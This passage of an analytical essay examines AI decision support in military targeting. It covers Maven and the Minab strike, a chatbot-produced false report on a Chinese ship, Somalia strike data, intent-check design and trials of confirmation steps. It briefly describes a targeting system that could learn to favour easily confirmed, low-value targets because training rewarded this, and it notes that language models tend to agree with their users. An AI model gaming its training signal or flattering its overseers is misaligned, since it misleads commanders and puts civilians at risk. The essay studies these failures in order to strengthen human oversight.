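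These accounts can be reconciled. The officials in March spoke less than two weeks after the strike, and the human error they meant could have produced the bad entry that Maven later used. The September account is broader and comes from people closer to the inquiry, but outsiders cannot tell what "overreliance" refers to or how much it mattered without seeing the review.

If an officer accepted the site because Maven had recommended it, she made a commission error. But commanders also disregarded a correct warning on the same screens, which is more like the Air France 447 crew's error than the Patriot crews'. Telling these commanders to trust their software less might not have helped, because they needed to trust its warnings more.

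Without AI, staff working from the same database would have found the same entry for a naval base and might well have put it on the target list. They probably would not have prepared 1,000 targets for the first day, though, so a minor naval site might have waited long enough for someone to look at it again. On this view, the software contributed mainly by increasing the number of targets beyond what the staff could check.

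"Overreliance" could also describe a staffing decision. If Pentagon leaders cut the people who protected civilians because they expected software to do that work, they relied too much on AI without ever seeing a recommendation from it, so a confirmation screen would not have corrected the mistake.

The delay in reviewing the strike made it harder for others to learn from it. The military normally assesses damage from a notable strike in three stages. It completed the first two within a week, according to Cohen, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all relevant images and intelligence, but nobody had ordered this stage by early July. An American official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. CNN's other sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead at once and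 that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. If so, staff who were still choosing targets lacked some of the best evidence about how far to trust their own data.

### The report on the Chinese ship

The clearest case of misplaced trust in a chatbot caused no deaths. In September 2026, CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because an intelligence report wrongly said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

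An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the error and called off the operation.

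The account relies entirely on four anonymous sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was going. It is also unclear who decided to look again or what made them suspicious. One source's claim that the episode "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted, and countries sometimes board foreign ships without starting a war.

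Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is probably right about the analyst, who seems to have passed on a serious claim without confirming it. The analyst also had material on the ship's manifest, which may have included some of the evidence needed to catch the error. The mistake is harder to judge because CNN could not say what the manifest listed or whether the analyst read it. A vague or false manifest would make the mistake more forgivable.

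Automation bias is a weaker explanation for the officers who received the report. It came in the usual format from an analyst whose job was to write such reports, and they may not have known that a chatbot was involved. If so, they trusted a colleague and a procedure, and advice about the weaknesses of AI would have helped them little unless the report also disclosed the chatbot's role. The first use of AI introduced the mistake, but the second may have done as much harm by removing the signs that would have made a reader cautious.

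Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question or explain where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. An analyst working by hand could also have misread the manifest, but she would have known which document she was relying on.

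The incident is also some evidence that people can catch such errors. Somebody examined the intelligence before anyone boarded, and the military recalled an operation already under way. However, the officials had time that a Patriot crew does not have, because a cargo ship moves slowly, boarding it takes preparation, and aircraft can turn back. The claim was also so serious that somebody was likely to check it. A report that wrongly placed an ordinary weapons store in a warehouse might not have received the same attention.

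Asking the commander to confirm the purpose of the operation would probably not have revealed the mistake, because stopping a shipment of nuclear components was presumably what the commander wanted to do. The useful question was how anyone knew what was on board. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so whether anyone asks it may depend on the unit.

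### Early Maven use in Somalia

Individual cases can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, tried to look at a whole campaign. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Namir Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase there. The main figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike and the changes in the table are calculated from them.

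| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

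The increase per strike is also uncertain. The rates of one in seven and one in five correspond to about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. The figures therefore give some reason to doubt that Maven made strikes safer, but they are only weak evidence that strikes became more dangerous.

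Even a larger difference would not show that Maven caused it. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

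The Intercept, which published the investigation jointly with Airwars, acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role without knowing how many strikes used Maven, which is classified. The counts also cover only alleged strikes and the minimum number of documented deaths. If local reporting improved or worsened over the four years, the figures would change even if the strikes did not.

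A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon could do this with its own records. Outsiders could make a cruder comparison between the months after the rules changed but before Maven arrived and the months after it arrived. That would hold the main rule change constant, but the first period is short and might contain too few strikes to show anything.

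The Somalia figures also can't show whether automation bias played a role, because they don't include what any operator saw or decided. The early software may have deserved little trust. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. But the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the terrain there may not have been new to the models, and The Intercept does not apply these detection rates to Somalia. Operators who saw the software fail that often might also have learned to ignore it.

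A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can still contribute to a wrong decision. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. One of the men inside, Barakat, said they were farm workers on their way home. He lost an arm, and his two friends died. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

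If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the men in it. Before Maven, the military would have missed the men, and they would have driven on. It is impossible to tell from public information whether the commander deferred too much to the software or misjudged a vehicle near a raid, as he might have if a soldier had spotted it.

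### Whether AI makes targeting more accurate

Supporters of these systems say the technology protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and had better prepared the military to win wars in a "responsible, precise" way. The quoted response contains no figures on errors or civilian deaths. Shabibi found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, although missing records would also make an improvement hard to detect.

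The best evidence for supporters of AI-assisted targeting is indirect. In Skitka's flight simulator study, people with an automated aid did better than people without it on the events the aid handled correctly, which were most of them, but worse on the rest. Software can also detect things that people miss, as it did at Barisha, and the same ability could be used to find a school bus instead of an enemy car. An army that used it to check for civilians before each strike might prevent deaths that a tired analyst would not.

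Minab is perhaps the strongest argument for more automation. The analyst's note didn't reach the target database because nobody had connected the two systems, and the database was out of date partly because people had to update it by hand. Software that compared each entry with analysts' notes and recent images could have found the school in seconds. Central Command seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This argument supports using AI to check targets, but it does not show that using AI to find more targets makes anyone safer.

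People who argue about accuracy often mean different things by it. An algorithm can detect vehicles accurately but be poor at identifying who is inside them. A missile can be accurate in that it lands where its crew aimed it, as the one in Minab apparently did. Neither kind of accuracy shows a commander whether the target is military or how many bystanders will die. A supplier could improve both for years without much effect on civilian deaths.

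The number of strikes matters as well:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

If software doubles the number of strikes, civilian deaths per strike must fall by half to keep the total the same. In Somalia, where strikes rose to 2.4 times their earlier number, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58%. A system could therefore make each strike safer and still lead to more civilian deaths, so supporters who cite deaths per strike and critics who cite total deaths can both be right.

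More strikes might end a war sooner, or replace ground fighting and heavier bombing that would have killed more people. A count of strikes and deaths can't rule this out, but it depends on the additional strikes achieving something. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

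Other former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up. If they are right, limiting how many targets a staff can approve before someone has checked them may protect civilians more than making the software more accurate. An army could test this by giving two similar staffs the same software, letting one nominate targets freely and limiting the other to the number it can recheck, then counting the planted errors each lets through.

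## How an intent check is built

A staff that approves only as many targets as it can recheck still has to decide what a recheck involves. For example, a target database lists a building as the barracks of an enemy battalion. An analyst last verified the entry six years ago, and the targeting software has nominated the building for a strike at 2 a.m. The commander wants to keep the battalion from reaching a river crossing before Friday. Nobody on the staff knows that the battalion moved out in the spring, or that about 60 people who lost their homes in the fighting now sleep in the building.

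The simplest checkpoint is a message on an officer's screen that reads, "Strike barracks, 02:00. Approve?" She can truthfully answer yes because the coordinates are right, the building is not on the no-strike list, the bomb suits the structure, and she wants to hit the battalion. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target, compares ways of striking it, and orders the strike. A user could do all of this without stating the strike's purpose.

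SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, divides human control over autonomous weapons into the questions of who, what, when and how (SIPRI 2020). An intent check has to cover these four questions and a fifth, why.

### What triggers the check, and who answers

Whether an action needs an intent check should depend on whether anyone can undo it and how far its effects could spread. Strikes and boardings would both need one. A rule limited to lethal force would leave out the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, which might have caused a crisis without a shot. Releasing malware would also need a check, because it can spread well beyond the target network. In 2017, Russian malware directed at Ukraine spread around the world and crippled the shipping company Maersk. A software agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, would need a check before wiping a server or sending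 an order to a unit, but not before drafting the order.

If only large actions require an intent check, an agent or a hurried staff can unintentionally avoid it by splitting a large action into small ones. Deleting one file may be too trivial to need a check, but deleting 10,000 can destroy a logistics database. The trigger therefore has to depend on their combined effect. Similarly, an officer who approves 50 targets with one click has not confirmed 50 specific actions. A change of weapon, time or aim point should also reopen the check.

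Officers' time is probably a smaller obstacle to checking every strike at Maven's pace than getting a recent picture of every target. Harper's figures for the Iran campaign would mean about 342 checks a day. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 86 hours, or the work of 11 officers on eight-hour shifts. The first day of the war, with its 1,000 targets, would have needed about 31 officers. Both numbers are small compared with Maven's 100,000 users. Getting recent pictures takes aircraft, satellites and analysts that are also needed for other tasks.

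The person who answers an intent check must know the action's purpose and have the authority to cancel it. A general has both but can't examine 342 targets a day, while a junior operator may have the time but know little beyond the target's number. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph on autonomous weapons, Deveraux (2026) recommends certifying the people who plan for and use such weapons, and warns against keeping the authority to release them at unnecessarily high levels. That seems right for intent checks too, provided whoever receives the authority also receives the commander's guidance in writing. For the barracks, a night-shift major who has read the guidance and did not nominate the target would be suitable.

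People of any rank should be able to stop an action, even if approving one requires seniority. In a letter about the Minab strike, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. One such procedure would let any analyst place a hold on an entry. Only a named officer could lift the hold, after writing down the reason.

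### Stating the purpose

The officer should have to state the purpose, the specific action, and what would make the action wrong. For the barracks she might write: "Destroy the building at 02:00 to keep the battalion from reaching the crossing before Friday. Cancel if the battalion is elsewhere." The last sentence is probably the most useful because it turns a general aim into a question that can be checked against evidence, namely whether the battalion is in the building.

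The officer has to write the purpose herself. Air Force Times reports that Claude, used inside Maven, drafted automated legal justifications for strikes. Software that can do that can also draft a purpose, and an officer who accepts a drafted one has confirmed little more than one who clicks yes. Staff can also get around the requirement by pasting the same sentence into every form. Asking for one fact specific to the current target would make this harder.

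To compare the purpose with the action, she can assume that the strike works perfectly and ask whether it brings the commander any closer to what he wants. If the building collapses at 2 a.m. while the battalion is 30 kilometres away, the battalion still reaches the crossing. She can see that the strike is pointless without knowing about the families. Asking about the purpose would save them here only by luck, because the strike would have served the purpose if the battalion had stayed and the families had moved in beside it.

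Some mismatches with the commander's intent don't show up in any single strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a decision support system could learn to favour lower-value targets because they are easy to confirm, if its developers inadvertently rewarded this during training. Each recommended target would be lawful, and destroying it would do some good. An officer would notice the pattern only by reviewing a week of strikes together and asking whether they achieved what the commander wanted. Staff therefore need to check whole lists periodically as well as individual strikes.

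A language model could do part of the comparison by checking the officer's statement against the commander's guidance and the plans of other units. It might well catch a bridge strike scheduled two hours too early. But the model that produced the recommendation would be poorly suited to checking it, and language models tend to agree with their users. It would be safer to let the software flag problems but not approve strikes.

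### Showing the evidence

The screen should show the evidence for each fact on which the officer's statement depends, and where that evidence came from. For the barracks, it would show that the only source is six years old, and that there is no image from this year and no information about who is inside. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, suggests asking "Is this still actually a military target?" and, even if it is, whether there are civilians in it.

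Somebody has to be available to answer Bryant's second question, because a screen with a field for civilian presence is of little use if nobody fills it in. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

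The screen should show when someone last looked at the building, which may be long before someone last approved the entry. According to Senator Kaine's letter, the Minab school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". An entry like that could show a recent approval date with a seven-year-old picture. The screen should also state any gaps in words, because "no image since 2020" is harder to overlook than an empty box.

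The officer also needs to know whether the software suits the conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants every military AI system to come with a document that lists its training data, its known failures and the uses it isn't certified for. That document would be too long to read at 1:30 in the morning, but the checkpoint could use it to warn her, for example, that nobody had tested the vehicle detector in snow.

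### Silence, expiry and aborting

Under an intent check, no answer counts as a refusal. If the officer hasn't answered by 1:50, the request can go to a deputy, and if the deputy hasn't answered by 2:00, the strike lapses and the staff must submit it again. A system that went ahead without an answer would give the officer only a veto, even if it displayed a confirmation screen. Defence against incoming missiles may leave no time to wait, which is the usual argument for advance authorisation.

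The system also has to be safe while it waits for the check. An aircraft can circle until it runs low on fuel, but a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both the old copy and the new one unusable. The check should therefore come before the first step that nobody can undo, which may come well before the step that looks dangerous.

An approval should expire when the facts behind it may have changed. Suppose that facts of a certain kind stay true for an average time T, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance that one has changed after a time t is then

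1 − e^(−t/T)

If buildings keep the same use for 30 years on average, a six-year-old entry has an 18% chance of being wrong. A staff with 1,000 such entries should expect about 180 errors. In a war, when soldiers disperse and families flee, the average is probably much shorter than 30 years.

A commander who will accept a 1% chance that a fact has changed can let an approval last for about a hundredth of T, the average time before that fact changes. For the use of a building, that is about 110 days. If a battalion stays in one place for ten days on average, an approval that depends on its presence can last 2.4 hours. For a missile launcher that moves every two hours on average, the limit is 72 seconds. When an approval depends on several facts, the one that changes fastest sets the limit, so approval for the barracks should last 2.4 hours at most, even though the building will be there for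 years. The approval period should start when somebody gathered the evidence, not when the officer gave approval.

Until the bomb is released, anyone on the radio should be able to stop the strike with one word. With a laser-guided bomb, the crew may still have a few seconds after release to steer it into open ground. The screen should show how much time remains to abort, because an officer who believes she can still abort later may approve more readily. The orders to prepare, fire and abort must also be impossible to confuse, unlike those in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown.

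### What to record

The record should contain the officer's statement, her name, how long she took, and what her screen showed. The screen matters because someone may correct the database afterwards, which would make her decision look careless or inexplicable. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the military to keep logs and the AI's written reasoning in a form that people can read. That would help an investigator, although a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer. This may be why Rosen and Anderson-Samways separately ask for "faithful" ones.

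The record should also include refusals and lapsed requests, because without them nobody can tell whether the checkpoint ever stops anything. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, recommends after-action reports on where AI choices worked as well as where they failed, and independent boards to investigate every failure. Deveraux suggests a formal database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. Either approach would let units learn from each other's errors, provided that people don't expect to be punished for reporting their own mistakes.

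### Five variants

Designers can strengthen a plain approval in several ways, and each is aimed at a different kind of error.

The officer can look at pictures of the building without the label "barracks" and write down what she thinks it is before she sees the machine's judgment, so the label can't influence her first answer. Holbrook's participants also answered before the robot did, and many still deferred to it, so the system should keep her first answer and ask for a reason if she changes it.

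Stating the purpose in words is meant to catch strikes on valid targets that don't help the commander, and does little about false information.

A second person can catch something the first overlooked, especially if she can't see the first person's answer. But this works less well if both rely on the same software, because they may both repeat its answer. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this problem "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that shared models reduce the diversity of thought that would let people notice what the models miss.

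A second independent source is meant to catch bad data, but independence is hard to judge during a fight. Ramos (2026) explains this from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were among the wounded.

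Ramos had three sources that agreed, but they may not have been independent. Men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see movement as hostile. The intercepts also seem to have been evidence only that the enemy was nearby, not that it was in that spot. Ramos thinks an AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But it would have needed some input that contradicted the others, such as the positions of his own side.

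Finally, a fresh check shortly before execution is meant to catch changes since the last look. The table applies each variant to the barracks.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prompt | Nothing beyond a mistaken click | Errors in the entry or the plan |
| Own judgment first | The pictures alone don't establish that this is a barracks | The move, if the only pictures are six years old |
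| Purpose in words | The strike is pointless unless the battalion is inside, and no recent evidence places it there | Civilians living beside a battalion that stayed |
| Second person | The age of the entry, if the first officer overlooked it | An error in the file that both people read |
| Second independent source | Radio intercepts from the battalion's new position | The families, who don't use military radios |
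| Fresh check at 1:30 | No sentries or military vehicles, and washing on the lines | People who stay indoors |

Writing down the purpose takes the least effort of the five and helps the officer choose among the others by identifying the fact that most needs checking. Only the fresh check is likely to reveal the families directly. A staff with the capacity for only two of the five would probably do best with these two, at least for buildings.

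### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Nuclear forces have used checkpoints like these for decades. American rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers verify the codes in a launch order and then turn their switches at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to operate alone, and a second crew elsewhere must normally do the same before the missiles launch.

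Many nuclear weapons also contain a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Later versions shut down after too many wrong attempts. The weapon stays locked if the code never arrives, and an officer who steals it still can't use it.

These arrangements test whether an order is genuine and leave its purpose to the president. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and eventually forced him out of the service. The two-person rule is designed to stop a rogue or careless individual, and a crew that debated the wisdom of each order would undermine deterrence. An intent check requires the person to ask roughly what Hering asked, so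 it can copy the mechanics of the two-person rule but needs a different question.

Modern American nuclear warheads contain two switches called strong links, and both must close before the weapon can arm. One closes only when it receives a pattern of electrical pulses too complicated to occur by accident, which engineers treat as proof that a person means to arm the weapon. The other closes only when sensors detect the conditions of real flight, such as a missile's acceleration. A targeting checkpoint could likewise require one confirmation that the strike serves the commander's purpose and another that the target is still what the database lists.

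The nuclear precedent has limits, because nuclear crews train constantly for an order that has never come, while a targeting officer might confirm dozens of real strikes in a shift. With that much repetition, a procedure that felt momentous at first can become routine.

### What changed in Maven after Minab

On 22 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the school strike. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets, and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

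Nearly all of this tests facts, with the possible exception of the review of planned targets. That review tests intent if the reviewer asks whether the commander still needs a building destroyed, rather than only whether it is still a barracks. Nobody has published the procedures, so outsiders can't tell which question reviewers ask.

Starting with facts was right, since the Minab entry misidentified the building. The new Maven would probably flag the six-year-old barracks too. But if the battalion had left and 60 army recruits had moved in instead of 60 civilians, the building would still be a barracks and the recent pictures would show soldiers. Maven would have nothing to flag, even though the strike would not protect the crossing.

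Keating says the upgrades get Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. The officer then receives a recommendation that has already passed a check, which may make her less likely to check it herself. Rereading the same database would not have found the school, so she could judge the recommendation better if the screen showed what the review had examined.

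According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts propose a more independent test: an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. The public map and the military database have different origins, so they are unlikely to share an error. However, an enemy could relabel its barracks as a clinic, so a mismatch should lead to human review rather than automatic removal of the target.

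Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags the barracks and the officer cancels the strike, the entry will still read "barracks" until someone changes it. A good checkpoint would send the correction to the database and keep the hold in place until someone entered it.

### Published proposals

Writers who want confirmation before autonomous action disagree about when the important judgment takes place. ARI puts it in the last few seconds and wants Congress to require a "5-second minimum human decision window before autonomous lethal engagement". Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt.

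ARI bases the five-second minimum on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that awareness keeps improving until about seven. But ARI also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it. If so, five seconds is too short for the rule's main purpose, although ARI calls it a minimum, not a guarantee. The rule may be more valuable for requiring anyone who wants to remove the human decision to justify doing so.

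Deveraux places human judgment much earlier. He argues that the Pentagon should not fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, because people have already designed it, given it a mission and decided where to use it. He thinks planning by a trained and certified staff can supply the human judgment needed to launch. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, who argues that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

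He is right that a click in the final seconds adds little to a careful plan, but if that plan relies on a six-year-old entry, the bomb would still hit the families' shelter. His view and ARI's are easier to reconcile if the staff divide the facts by how quickly they change. Planners can settle in advance whether destroying barracks would protect the crossing, but shortly before the strike somebody has to check who is in the building.

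Rosen and Anderson-Samways would have the Pentagon designate "a specific individual in the chain of command" as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They would also require operators to review "each AI-generated target at each stage in the targeting cycle". Unlike ARI's time limit, their proposal clearly covers decision support systems, so it would apply to the barracks even if a pilot dropped the bomb. If the review requirement meant one review in each of the five phases after the commander's guidance, 342 targets a day would need 1,710 reviews. Most of these could easily become repetitions, as seems to have happened with the Minab entry. Asking a different question at each stage would help prevent this.

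Neither ARI nor Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require the officer to write down what the strike is for. Under either proposal, a named officer with enough time could carefully confirm that the target is a barracks without checking whether striking it would serve the intended purpose.

Others would vary the requirement with the circumstances. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but wants a person to make every lethal decision in close ground combat. Mackiewicz wants rules that "mandate human verification for lethal actions", especially where civilian deaths are likely. Stressing those cases helps only if the staff already suspect that civilians are present. Nobody suspects that there are civilians in the barracks, so a rule that reserved its strictest check for likely civilian deaths would give this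 strike a lighter one.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, questions the focus on human control. It recommends that international talks on autonomous weapons concentrate on reducing mistaken engagements through a range of practices that together form a safety net. By that standard, a checkpoint is worth having only if it reduces mistaken strikes, and an army that could prevent more of them by improving its databases should do that instead. In practice the two overlap, since a checkpoint that displays the age of every database entry also shows the army which entries to fix.

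Hudson proposes a rule under which grave civilian casualties would trigger a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account of what happened. These steps would come too late for the people in the barracks, but they could prevent another strike based on an equally old entry.

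## How well confirmation steps catch errors

The best evidence on confirmation steps comes from medicine, software development and office work, because nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of an intent check with a targeting staff. Researchers in these fields can plant an error and count how many people notice it. The counts are mostly low, and they vary with what people have to do to confirm.

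### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think before accepting advice, such as a checklist or a required pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then chose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. In the forcing versions, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

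The table covers the choice of ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed bad advice by a quarter, but they still did much worse on the questions where the AI gave bad advice than people with no AI. When the complete answer was scored, including the substitute, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an army that let officers choose their own designs might lose the benefit.

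The overall scores are almost equal, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate on the questions the AI got right. Based on the table, people chose the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions when they saw the suggestion at once, and on about 67% with forcing. This five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be chance, but if it is real, it matters a great deal for software that is nearly always right. With an error rate of 2%, forcing would prevent about 0.4 wrong decisions in every hundred and cause about 4.9. It would be worth using only if acting on a wrong recommendation were at least 13 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Many people would accept that ratio for a strike on an occupied building, but probably not for a routine supply order.

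Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants, including five studies on national security. One study found that people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own were more likely to go along with its mistakes, which supports having people judge first.

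The most recent test with professionals found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer.

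On the last ten sounds, participants who judged first got 52% right and the others got 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. The first answers of those who judged first stayed equally accurate throughout, but they lost confidence in those answers faster than they lost trust in the AI.

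A person who has made her own judgment still has to decide whether to rely on it or on the software's output, and a published accuracy of 96% is a strong reason to rely on the software. An officer in that position would need a running count of the software's recent errors.

### Questions about a plan

An intent check asks about a proposed action as a whole, so it is more like reviewing a plan than answering a quiz. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

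People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was statistically clear only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no questions. Answering both kinds of questions didn't help, and participants thought the "what if" questions were more useful.

The paper also includes a statistical model in which the questions about assumptions appear to lower accuracy. The model's results may be reversed, however, because in it people also do better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, while the raw counts show the opposite. If the results are reversed, the questions worked better than the raw comparison suggests.

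For the barracks strike, a question about assumptions would be "What shows that the battalion is still there?" A "what if" question would be "What if the strike took place at four instead of two?" The experiment gives some reason to prefer the question about assumptions, which is similar to asking the officer to write down what would make the strike wrong.

### Explanations and warnings

Suppliers often propose to reduce over-reliance by having the software explain its outputs. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants in total found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a wheel visible in the picture might meet that condition, but one that cites a pattern in three months of intercepted calls would not.

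Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve their decisions' accuracy. In one experiment they describe, radiologists saw heatmaps highlighting the areas on which the AI had based its conclusion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A targeting screen that circles a suspected launcher could likewise draw an operator's attention away from the bus parked beside it.

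Warnings have a better record. In a 2023 hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti summarise, people who learned that the AI could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, which led to better decisions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, similarly found in three experiments in a medical setting that warnings reduced the bias people acquired from the AI. However, the participants were volunteers in short experiments. The commanders who approved the Minab strike also had warnings, and bypassed them.

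It may matter when people get time to examine a case, as well as how much time they get. In another experiment in the review, people with less time to decide after seeing the AI's answer stuck more closely to it, while people with more time to look beforehand relied more on their own judgment. The effect varied with the task, but an officer with two minutes per target might do better to spend one of them studying the pictures before the recommendation appears.

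### The Therac-25

A check that works at first can stop working as people get used to it. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six people between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, describes the accidents in *Medical Devices*.

The operator set up the machine by hand in the treatment room, then typed the settings again at a console outside. The machine would not start unless the two sets matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy the settings by pressing the return key. After that, the two sets could match without anyone having entered the values twice.

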